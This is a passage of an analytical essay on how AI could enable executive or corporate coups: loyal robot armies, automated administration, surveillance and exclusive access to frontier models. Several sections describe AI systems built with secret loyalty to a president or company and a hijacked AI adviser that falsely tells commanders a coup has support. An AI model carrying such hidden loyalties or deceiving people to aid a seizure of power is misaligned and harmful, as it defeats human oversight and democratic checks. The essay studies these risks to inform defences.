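Davidson doubts that a leader with such an army would use much open violence, because the leader would want people to keep seeing his rule as legitimate. He would ignore checks on his power one after another. Drones would make protesters go home, probably without shooting many of them. Officials who refused to cooperate would lose their jobs or go to prison, and it would gradually become clear that nobody could stop him.

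### Would an army loyal to the president be lawful?

Using such an army for a coup would be illegal by definition, but Davidson thinks on AXRP that current law might allow an American president to have one built. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and makes no exception for robots. Davidson cannot be confident that its text forbids a robot army that obeys only the president. He thinks such an army would clearly violate its intent, because the Constitution was meant to limit the president's control over the military, and soldiers owe their loyalty to the Constitution.

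Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gives two reasons why the text might prevail. Under the unitary executive theory, a prominent legal theory, the president personally controls the whole executive branch. The Supreme Court also tends to favor what a text says over what its authors intended. But a literal reading can produce odd results. As a slightly silly example, Filan says he is only 90 percent sure the Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

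The Constitution also limits the president more than this exchange suggests. It lets Congress raise armies, fund them for at most two years at a time and make rules for them. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted soldiers do swear to obey the president, but in accordance with military law, which requires them to obey only lawful orders. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential instructions that exceeded what Congress had allowed. In 1952 the court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

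Most of these limits depend on holding a person responsible. Someone can sue the captain, and a soldier who follows a plainly criminal order can face a court martial. A robot swears no oath and can't be deterred by punishment. A court could stop a president from buying robots that put his orders first only if it found that the purchase or the design broke a law, and it is unclear which law that would be.

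Davidson therefore seems right that the law has a gap, though a court might well rule against the president, and Congress could close the gap with a statute. The timing of a ruling may matter more than the legal merits, because if the court ruled after the robots were in service, someone would still have to enforce the ruling against a president who commanded them.

### How much of the army would have to be automated

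A plotter might need to control only a small part of the army. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a force in which 10 percent of the AI systems are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The coup succeeds because nothing stops the 10 percent from acting. The same reasoning applies if their loyalty is open.

A careful designer might set military robots to do nothing during a coup, to keep them out of politics. That would stop them from joining the coup, but also from defending the government against it.

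The same setting would matter in an army that was only partly automated. Take the hundred battalions from the earlier example, of which ten act for the plotter, and suppose that it takes fifteen to stop them. If the other ninety all have human commanders, one commander in six has to resist. Now replace sixty of the ninety with machines that stay inactive:

| | Ninety human battalions | Thirty human battalions, sixty inactive machine battalions |
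|---|---|---|
| Share of human commanders who must resist | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| Battalions that resist if 3 in 10 commanders are willing | 27 | 9 |
| Outcome | The coup fails | The coup succeeds |

The commanders in both armies are equally brave, but fewer of those in the partly automated army would probably resist, because they can work out that resistance is less likely to succeed.

Loyal machines would also make the plotter's own side more dependable. The plotter has to recruit human conspirators one by one, and any of them can reveal the plot or lose their nerve.

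Davidson's case is much less worrying if the other 90 percent of the force are human soldiers. The plotter then has to make them hesitate, as plotters do now, and could lose if they resisted together. The location of the loyal machines also matters, because robots on ships in the Pacific cannot occupy a capital. The automated share of the army is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless we also know where the machines are and what they do in a crisis.

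### Military autonomy in 2026

The robot soldiers in these scenarios did not exist in 2026. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that American military AI mostly helped people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

Targeting had changed the most. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of the 2026 war with Iran, with help from Palantir's software platform, the Maven Smart System. An official told a journalist that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude had raised it to 5,000.

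Drones still depended heavily on people. Russia and Ukraine each built millions of unmanned systems a year, but most relied on the skill of their pilots. A growing number in Ukraine trailed a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot so that the enemy could not jam the signal. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices performed about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Even Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry bulky sensors and stay on approved roads, sometimes needed instructions from a remote human operator. An exact count of autonomous weapons would be hard to produce because there is no agreed definition of the term, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

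However, the pressure to automate was growing. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that American formations "will be hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Jamming added to the pressure, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can act alone. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advised the military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

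On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The plan includes new career paths for the people who will operate them (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

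A memo of 30 November calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, with scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation passes (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

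The new command will still depend on human operators, who can refuse orders, so this is not an army loyal to one leader. But these steps show that a government can begin to unify its unmanned forces before the legislature has agreed to the final arrangement.

AI could also make soldiers less likely to refuse illegal orders, even where it does not replace them. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An operator who approves one recommendation after another at that speed has little chance to notice that an order is illegal.

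### Is seizing hard power harder than it looks?

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on his knowledge of military bureaucracy to argue that a rogue AI trying to overthrow a government would have to capture the military's weapons, build its own or persuade the armed forces to stand down. He argues that each of these is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. His argument concerns takeover by AI, and some of its points apply much better than others to coups by people.

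His point about the slow pace of military change applies almost completely here. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. A president who wanted robots loyal to him would have to get the same institution to adopt them, and it has more than two million troops and an enormous amount of equipment that only people can operate.

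Forethought answers that millions of AI researchers would advance military technology so fast that no army could afford to wait. Steckler's study of the barriers partly supports this, since he expects a total war with a country like China to lower most of them. But he thinks they would remain high in peacetime or a limited war. Even in a total war, the United States would need factories and substitutes for Chinese drone parts, and units would have to learn to fight in a new way. Forethought's scenario involves rising tension, which is well short of total war. Past procurement suggests that Steckler is more likely to be right about the next few years. This evidence would count for less if AI designed the weapons and robots built them.

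The physical security Steckler describes protects against outsiders far better than against a president. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. That would make it hard for a hacker or an AI company to seize the army. A president does not have to break in, because the crews already take orders that come down from him. The country's protection against him is the crews' willingness to refuse those orders, which automation would remove.

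The size of the armed forces is also less of an obstacle to a coup than to a rogue AI. Steckler counts roughly 750 American bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. An AI at war with the whole military would have to deal with all of them, but someone attempting a coup needs to control the capital while forces elsewhere hesitate for long enough. A tank battalion in Germany could not reach Washington in time to stop arrests there the same night.

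Steckler also requires that the AI want to seize power and that people be careless enough to let it. A human plotter already has the motive and may hand control to machines on purpose. Coup plotters have always tried to persuade the armed forces to stand down, and a head of government who tries this starts with legal authority and a familiar face.

Steckler's broader argument is that each obstacle to a takeover could be overcome, but that too many unlikely events would have to happen together. If a takeover required five independent steps, each with an even chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 3 percent. A head of government can skip some of the steps, and if only two remained, the chance would be 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an argument that makes a takeover by rogue AI look unlikely may be much weaker against an executive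 coup.

A leader could also build a personal guard of robots instead of slowly transforming the whole military. Forethought suggests that a head of government might do this by abusing procurement procedures. A few thousand robots near the capital would not require new doctrine for two million troops. But De Bruin's findings suggest that this would be risky, because a new presidential guard is the kind of rival force that provokes officers to attempt a coup, and they would have strong reason to do so before the guard was ready.

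### Hundreds of systems under one loyalty

Davidson says on AXRP that he does not know whether an AI company could secretly gain control of an automated military, and thinks it might be really hard. He calls it a simplification to imagine robots replacing human soldiers one for one. A real automated military would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment and interacting in complicated ways. The company would have to build loyalty to itself into every design, and the contractors' staff, their own AI, or military security teams looking for Chinese spies might notice.

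The doubt is weaker for a president, who could openly write the same requirement into every contract. The engineering would still be difficult. Each system would have to recognise the president's orders, put them above everyone else's, and keep doing so after every software update. The president could not easily check this in advance, since a realistic test would look very much like a rehearsal for a coup. He might therefore be nearly as unsure of his machines as earlier rulers were of their soldiers.

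Variety among military systems would protect a country less if they shared much of their software. Forethought expects that one AI project with a large lead might design most of these systems and reuse software across them, so a flaw or hidden loyalty could spread to most of them. A plotter also might need to control only one type of machine near the capital, provided that the hundreds of other types did not interfere. The more those types differed, the harder it would be to count on none of them interfering.

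## Automated administration: how a leader could remove checks step by step

In September 1972 a White House aide handed Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters showed it to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe. A year later Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor in the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months.

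No soldier took part in any of this. A head of government who removes checks through the administration depends for years on tax inspectors, prosecutors, police analysts, broadcasters and clerks. If loyal AI did their work, he could carry out an executive coup with little or no force and keep robot troops only as a last resort.

### Officials who stall, refuse or leak

The first step is to replace civil servants with AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a head of government who pushes for the state's AI systems to be loyal only to him. If he later wanted to cancel an election, a large part of the government's workforce would be AI systems that would help him do it, and the people who might have objected would already have lost their jobs.

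O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why human officials sometimes object. American civil servants are legally protected from dismissal if they refuse to break the law, and may be prosecuted under the next president if they comply. They also have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse unless the law requires its designers to build in a substitute, and the authors expect designers to aim for obedience by default.

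Leaks would also become rare. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not go to the press, so officials with something to hide would have a reason to give it their most controversial work. If an illegal programme takes a hundred people, each with an independent 3 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If AI does most of the work and only five people remain, the chance is 86 percent. A leader would pick discreet people, so the real numbers would differ, but cutting the staff would still make exposure much less likely.

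A leader could use AI to monitor officials instead of replacing them all. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians cannot see everything civil servants think and do. AI can merge personnel and other records once kept in separate systems, so an illiberal leader could identify officials he considers disloyal and punish them in large numbers. An official who would once have resisted by deliberately losing a file might now expect to be caught.

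Resistance by officials can undermine democracy, as when they stall a lawful policy that voters chose, and O'Keefe and his co-authors all think AI should have some role in government. But replacing officials with software that obeys every order removes their refusal to carry out illegal policies as well as their obstruction of lawful ones.

### The limits on an American president

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, made the fullest legal argument about this in a lecture in October 2025. The president's formal powers are already very broad, and in a line that DiNapoli (2026) quotes in a reply, the real constraint on them "has always been practical, not constitutional". A president could not use all his powers because he had too few people, too little time and a bureaucracy of millions that nobody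 could really supervise. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, names five ways in which AI could remove such limits:

| What would grow | What has limited it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and ended | The president's own constitutional powers, emergency statutes, and courts that usually defer |
| Law enforcement | The state could pursue only some violations | The duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed |
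| Government messaging | Messages took staff, time and money | The doctrine that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech |
| Secret national security work | People worked slowly enough for others to question them | Classification, the state secrets privilege and judicial deference |
| Control of the executive branch | One person cannot supervise millions | The unitary executive theory |

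The first four would let a president do more, while the fifth would give him control over how the whole executive branch did it. Rozenshtein calls AI a "cognitive proxy" for the president, and an interview with him, Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "oracle". Today, a president who wants to change how an agency decides a million applications a year has to persuade his appointees, who then have to persuade managers, who have to persuade thousands of caseworkers, many of whom will delay. If AI made the decisions, he could change how all the applications are decided by changing one instruction.

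Rozenshtein's example of an emergency begins with a foreign attack on the power grid or the banks. Within hours, the president has AI monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack ends after two days, but the monitoring continues and is ready for the next emergency. More than forty national emergencies were already in force when he spoke. Courts have often deferred to presidents in emergencies, as they did over Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and the internment of Japanese Americans, though Rozenshtein concedes famous exceptions, including the steel mills case.

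The theory behind the fifth mechanism is disputed. Leah Litman, Katherine Shaw and Melissa Murray argue that it rests on the same account of government that political scientists have linked to democratic decline and autocratic takeover, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Litman, Shaw & Murray on Is the Unitary Executive Democratic or Autocratic Governance?* (2026). Supporters would answer that voters choose the president but not the caseworkers. That answer is strongest while elections are fair, and a president with this much control over the state would be well placed to make them less fair.

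Rozenshtein says none of this requires superintelligence, and that tools available now or in the next few years would be enough. This seems right for surveillance and messaging. It is less convincing for the fifth mechanism, because a system that applied a president's wishes to millions of unfamiliar cases would need good judgment, and because American agencies are slow to adopt software.

### Finding and punishing opponents

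When the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. All of them had to be willing to do the work, and any of them could warn a target. Surveillance at that scale no longer needs as many willing people. Rozenshtein cites the Pentagon's Project Maven, in which twenty people using AI do video analysis that used to take two thousand. If the same ratio held for all police work, which it surely doesn't yet, 900 officers could do the work of 90,000.

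Russia's Investigative Committee now uses AI to search terabytes of video for suspects, including people it accuses of "extremism", according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. The law professor Matthew Tokson writes that cities around the world, including in the United States, already have networked cameras that use AI to detect crimes. He imagines a version that would detect virtually every crime committed outside the home. It could deter almost all such crime but also enable authoritarian abuse on an unprecedented scale (Legal Theory Blog, *Tokson on Artificial Intelligence and Near-Total Law Enforcement*, 2026).

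Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think that systems for flagging dangerous people will disappoint autocrats. Any such system needs a threshold. If it is low, the police harass innocent people and make new enemies, and if it is high, they miss real threats. Real opponents are also rare. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and classifies 99 percent of people correctly, it will find most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a threat.

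Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic goes too far, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. At 99.99 percent accuracy there would be about a hundred, which a police force could check by hand. Their argument that people adapt is stronger. Once people know which words and movements the system flags, they use other words and leave their phones at home, and the system makes mistakes because its data are out of date.

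Both arguments are about finding unknown opponents, but a leader attempting an executive coup mostly faces known ones. The legislators, judges, editors and party organisers who could stop a head of government are publicly known. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. If a leader had five thousand such people watched, even a 1 percent error rate would produce only fifty mistakes.

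After finding opponents, the leader still needs people like Walters to help punish them. Rozenshtein's version of automated enforcement treats everyone alike. A single system finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and issues orders that immigration officers simply carry out. He thinks courts might accept this, since a consistent system could be fairer than fallible officials. It would also be much harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set penalties assuming that prosecutors would ignore minor cases.

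A leader who wanted to stay in power would probably prefer selective enforcement to complete enforcement, which would hit his own supporters too. He could have AI detect everyone's offences and then pursue only his opponents', most of which would be real. The leniency toward his friends would be hard to challenge because, as Rozenshtein notes, the Supreme Court presumes that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. With AI doing this work, there would be no inspector or prosecutor to see that a case is political and put the file away instead of pursuing it.

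The use of such tools is already growing. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score for digital repression, which includes surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as in China and Russia. Feldstein and Joshi regard AI as a big factor, but the scores alone cannot show this, since governments can shut down the internet or block a website without AI.

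### What the public hears

The outcry over the Watergate prosecutor mattered because people heard about his dismissal and broadly agreed on what had happened. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which the public lacks this shared understanding. When Congress investigates, a government AI system sends out millions of personalised messages. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the investigation threatens police funding, along with made-up local crime figures. A law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch-hunt. Meanwhile, officials persuade social media companies to show less of the hearings.

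American law restricts this more than the scenario suggests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, although they may try to persuade them. Congress also forbids agencies to spend money on propaganda it has not authorised. Both rules would be hard to enforce during a scandal. It is also unclear how well mass persuasion by AI would work. 80,000 Hours says in *Extreme power concentration* that people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good.

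Propaganda and censorship have always depended on staff, who might rebel. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) reports in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist. Simonyan was pleased that they need no salary and that the police will not search their homes. Such presenters also will not stage a protest like Ovsyannikova's.

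Opponents have these tools too. Feldstein and Joshi write that in Hungary, exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped unseat Orbán. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones drove leaders from office. These cases are good evidence that controlling the main media is not enough to keep a leader in power today, but weaker evidence about a country where the government has much better AI than its opponents, since the Hungarian opposition could use roughly the same technology as the government.

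### Judges and legislators

A court can order a president to stop doing something, but it relies on other people to enforce the order. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The court's power therefore depends on officials, who tend to obey a ruling even when their superiors would rather they didn't. If AI systems ran the agencies and put the president's instructions first, the agencies could keep doing what a judge had ordered them to stop.

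Courts can block an illegal programme in advance if it takes months to set up, because someone has time to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could finish the work before a judge had read the complaint, leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. Victims may also not know whom to sue. If someone hacks a rival politician, for example, investigators may be unable to tell whether a government AI system did it.

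Legislatures depend on officials for information. When Congress investigates, it calls witnesses, and some of them tell the truth even though it ends their careers. Rozenshtein describes the use of AI in secret national security work as a "double black box", a term he takes from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner one is an AI system that even its designers cannot fully explain. A legislator who got past the secrecy might still find no official who knew why the system had acted.

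O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to gain the most from AI because it can act as a single body. Congress has hundreds of members from competing parties, many of whom want the president to succeed, and they would have to agree on what to use AI for before Congress could use it too. Congress's control of spending might also become a weaker check. Agencies without money have to send their staff home, but an automated agency with a few employees and a prepaid computing contract might keep running for some time.

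If the courts and the legislature failed, people could still protest, and police officers would have to decide whether to stop them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that surveillance doesn't ensure enforcement, because the people who carry out an autocrat's coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. A purely administrative takeover could therefore still fail at this stage, unless robots can replace the police or the public is too divided to protest. Public division alone may be enough for the takeover to succeed. In Venezuela many people protested, but most of the steps to remove checks had already become law.

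### Why automation may disappoint autocrats

Coup-proofing can weaken a government as well as an army. A clever interior minister could find allies for a coup, so autocrats have tended to appoint mediocre people who owe their positions to them, and their governments make worse decisions as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer two ways out of this problem. One is monitoring, which lets a ruler appoint capable people and watch them closely. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The other is substitution, in which AI does the job, so no subordinate is left who could betray the ruler. Russia's digital development minister said in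 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both statements are plans, and governments often miss such targets.

Local governments began to roll back the Chinese system in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, because it was too effective at exposing them. A ruler can order his subordinates to install such a system, but he still needs their work until the system can replace them.

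Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that the ruler needs engineers to build, repair and retrain the AI but cannot judge their work. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who sold the Roman throne. The engineers decide which threats the ruler hears about and how soon. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software, and engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

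When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted them from the mobilisation that autumn. It has to hold on to the whole profession because it cannot tell in advance which engineers it will need.

The objection is a good one for the AI of 2026, though a few hundred engineers are a smaller problem for a ruler than a hundred thousand officials. He can pay them extremely well and have them check one another. They also need a challenger to work for, because they can cut off a ruler's information but cannot seize power themselves. A bigger reason for doubt is that the engineers may not remain necessary. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that AI systems will soon run themselves. If that happened, the ruler would depend on whoever had set the AI's loyalties and on the AI itself,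 which might be much worse for him.

Most autocrats will also have to rent their AI from abroad. American companies will operate the Emirates' largest data centre, and the US government has shown that it can cut off access. In June 2026 it issued an export order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But a head of government in the country that leads in AI would have engineers who live under his own laws, and no foreign government could turn off his systems.

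### Concentration while elections continue

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In one of her scenarios, elections still take place, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI that favours the companies that made it. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best handouts. They are getting richer and do not much mind this arrangement. A small group decides on foreign policy and investment, and may end up controlling most of the decisions that matter.

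She argues that people have some power because others need their labour, and that nobody can take this power from them. Today, a billionaire who wants a hundred thousand people to do something has to find them, train them and offer them a project they are willing to work on. If AI could do all valuable work, he could buy computing power and run copies of an AI instead. He could turn money into power much faster, and most people would have no needed labour to withhold. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose its selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

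Hadshar argues that people may not understand what is happening well enough to unite against it, either because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately obscure them. She admits that such an outcome would be far more extreme than anything in history. If AI stopped improving today, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, which has historical precedent. Her scenario therefore requires much more capable AI than Rozenshtein's.

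Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, also distinguish the concentration of power from a coup. They study a technical failure in which AI agents, each acting within its permissions, could together make it impossible for civilian authorities to stop a computing system. They claim no political result, but an appendix describes what might follow. In "institutional capture", officials keep their posts while the systems around them settle the important decisions. In "authoritarian consolidation", an incumbent uses AI to weaken opponents and escape accountability. A coup requires more, including units that take sides, a contest over who is in command, and the removal of the sitting executive.

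Sahoo and Shenk consider consolidation probably more plausible than a coup, for two reasons. Modern democracies erode more often through elected leaders who extend their own power than through soldiers who seize it, and digital surveillance strengthens incumbents. Consolidation also requires only a person with a political project, not a group of AI agents acting together on their own. Sahoo and Shenk define a coup as the removal of the executive, so they count executive coups, such as a leader illegally cancelling an election, as consolidation. In Hadshar's scenario, a handful of people could come to rule a country without a coup and without anyone breaking the law.

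### Rulers who already hold most of the power

When China's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018, two of almost three thousand delegates voted against the change. A Chinese leader does not need AI to overcome the courts or the legislature. The resistance he still faces comes from local officials who hide bad news, rivals in the party, and protesters. In China or Russia, automated administration would do more to keep a ruler in power than to bring one to power.

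Some of this has happened in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population, at a scale that PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* calls previously unimaginable. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly twenty-five since then, according to research that Democracy Digest summarises. Digital tools may be one reason, but the number of coups was already falling before these tools spread.

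Elsewhere these tools have failed to prevent mass protest. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest against failing banks. This became a scandal, and later that year nationwide protests helped push the government to drop its Covid controls. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women without a hijab, but many women went on defying the rule. When millions of Iranians protested across every province in January 2026, the regime still needed people willing to shoot them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through extreme violence, with live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

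Autocrats also have worse information to feed into their AI systems, because local officials report whatever pleases the central government and frightened citizens hide what they think. A leader dismantling a democracy starts with accurate statistics and tax records and with people who still speak fairly openly, so AI might be more useful to him at first than to an established dictator. The advantage would fade as people became more afraid.

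Democracies have more checks to remove, and any of them may hold long enough for voters to change the government, as happened in Hungary. Where an autocrat has already removed them, people can only exert pressure by striking or protesting in the streets. *Extreme power concentration* points out that strikes would be ineffective if AI did all the work, and so would an uprising against an automated army.

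## Who controls the strongest AI

A head of government who wanted to automate the army and the ministries would have to get the AI from its developers, which in the United States are private companies. Executives at those companies could also misuse it. The best models could help with a coup long before they ran any military robots or government offices, because whoever controlled them could use them as advisers.

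### How access could narrow to a few people

Exclusive access could arise because fewer organisations build the best models, or because fewer people inside each organisation are allowed to use them. Forethought expects both. Training costs keep rising, and the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, according to a 2024 estimate. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs little, which favours the biggest developer. If AI took over AI research, the leading developer could widen its lead and use its money to buy up chips or lobby for rules that hold competitors back.

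Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close together in late 2026, so control narrowing to fewer companies remains a forecast. There are early signs of control narrowing inside companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model and later gave access to government partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The restriction made sense because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous if misused, but the same reasoning would justify restricting most of the abilities that would help with a coup.

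The people at the top may escape such restrictions. An executive could demand unmonitored use to save time, and a head of government could demand it for national security. For now a company cannot shut out its own researchers, because they need the model for their work. If AI did the research, the company could shut them out, and only a few senior people might still have access.

If AI progress sped up, any delay before public release would leave the public further behind. Suppose a company uses each new model for four months before releasing it. At the current pace, the public is four months behind. If progress became ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public more than three years behind, measured at today's pace. Outsiders might not know about this gap, because when Forethought wrote in 2025, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their unreleased models could do.

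### What a small group could do with it

Forethought calculates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, one company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Even if that estimate is ten thousand times too high, someone plotting a coup could still have at least a hundred thousand AI advisers, none of which would leak the plot to a journalist.

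Much of the work AI systems did for a leader seeking power would look like ordinary politics. They could tell a head of government which legislators to court, write different appeals for different voters and look for gaps in the constitution. For each step of democratic backsliding, they could draft hundreds of legal arguments for the leader to choose from. AI might help less with persuasion, since people seem to resist manipulation fairly well. It could help most with hacking and weapons research, because an unknown software flaw or a new weapon can be used without persuading anyone. However, making weapons requires factories, which are hard to hide unless robots do the building.

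One of Forethought's scenarios is a military coup that needs no new weapons. Officers throughout an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters take control of it and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. In the example of the hundred battalions, ninety commanders stayed in barracks because none knew what the others would do. An adviser they all trusted could falsely tell all of them at once that the others supported the coup.

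In a normal political fight, both sides can hire lawyers, pollsters and security experts of similar quality. Opponents of a group with exclusive access to the strongest AI would have to use older models, perhaps from the company they were trying to stop. How much this would hurt them depends on the field. A sound legal argument found with last year's model can still win in court, though the ruling only helps if someone enforces it. In hacking, a side that is a few months behind may never find the flaw that the other side is exploiting. The opponents would also start late, because they could not respond to preparations they had not noticed.

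### A head of government, a company, or both

Exclusive access is worth more to some people than to others, because a coup also needs things that a model cannot supply.

| | Head of government alone | Company leaders alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hold | Legal command of the army and agencies, control of secrets, a claim to speak for voters | The models, the computing power and the staff who train them | All of this |
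| What they lack | Models and engineers of their own | Any lawful claim to the obedience of soldiers or officials | Good reason to trust each other |
| Who could stop them | Companies that refuse to help, courts, legislators, officials, soldiers | The government, rival companies, their own employees | Courts, legislators, rival companies, employees, and any soldiers and officials not yet replaced |

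A head of government can order agencies to buy AI and decide who has clearance to use it, but he can't train or check a model himself. He needs a company's help or a developer of his own. In Forethought's scenario of an executive coup, he gets his own developer by putting all frontier development under a new agency, citing national security. With sole access to the agency's best models, he wins elections by landslides and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that he ordered, and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

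Company leaders start out in control of the AI, but they hold no public office that gives them authority over others. Forethought imagines a company that automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and declares himself acting head of state. The government could have inspected the factories or arrested him before he had the drones. The scenario therefore requires either progress too fast for officials to keep up with, or a government that already depends on the company, as in Cotra's argument about firms that sell AI to the army and the police.

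The chief executive of an AI company would also struggle to convince soldiers that a coup would succeed, because few of them would expect their comrades to accept a businessman as president. This obstacle matters much less if machines have replaced the soldiers.

If the head of government and the company formed an alliance, the company would no longer face government oversight or be in a position to refuse the government. These are the main obstacles to either one seizing power alone. The head of government could have the company's systems deployed quickly, keep the details secret and protect the company from regulators. The company could supply AI that put the two allies' interests first, and could tell him whether it did. The alliance could begin innocently, as a close commercial relationship in which each does the other favours.

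The allies would have good reason to fear each other. The company could build the AI to prefer its own leaders, and the head of government could jail them once he no longer needed them. Egypt's Free Officers took power together in 1952, and by the end of 1954 Nasser had put their first president, Naguib, under house arrest. That quarrel came after the coup had succeeded, so it would be unwise to rely on distrust as a safeguard, though it may deter some people from forming an alliance. Distrust also makes it likely that an alliance would end in rule by a single person.

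### Why a company would need to hide its AI's loyalty

A president can openly ask for military AI that obeys him, and he has a respectable argument for it because he is commander-in-chief. No army would sign a contract for robots that obeyed a company's chief executive, so company leaders who wanted control of the army's AI would have to make it secretly loyal to them.

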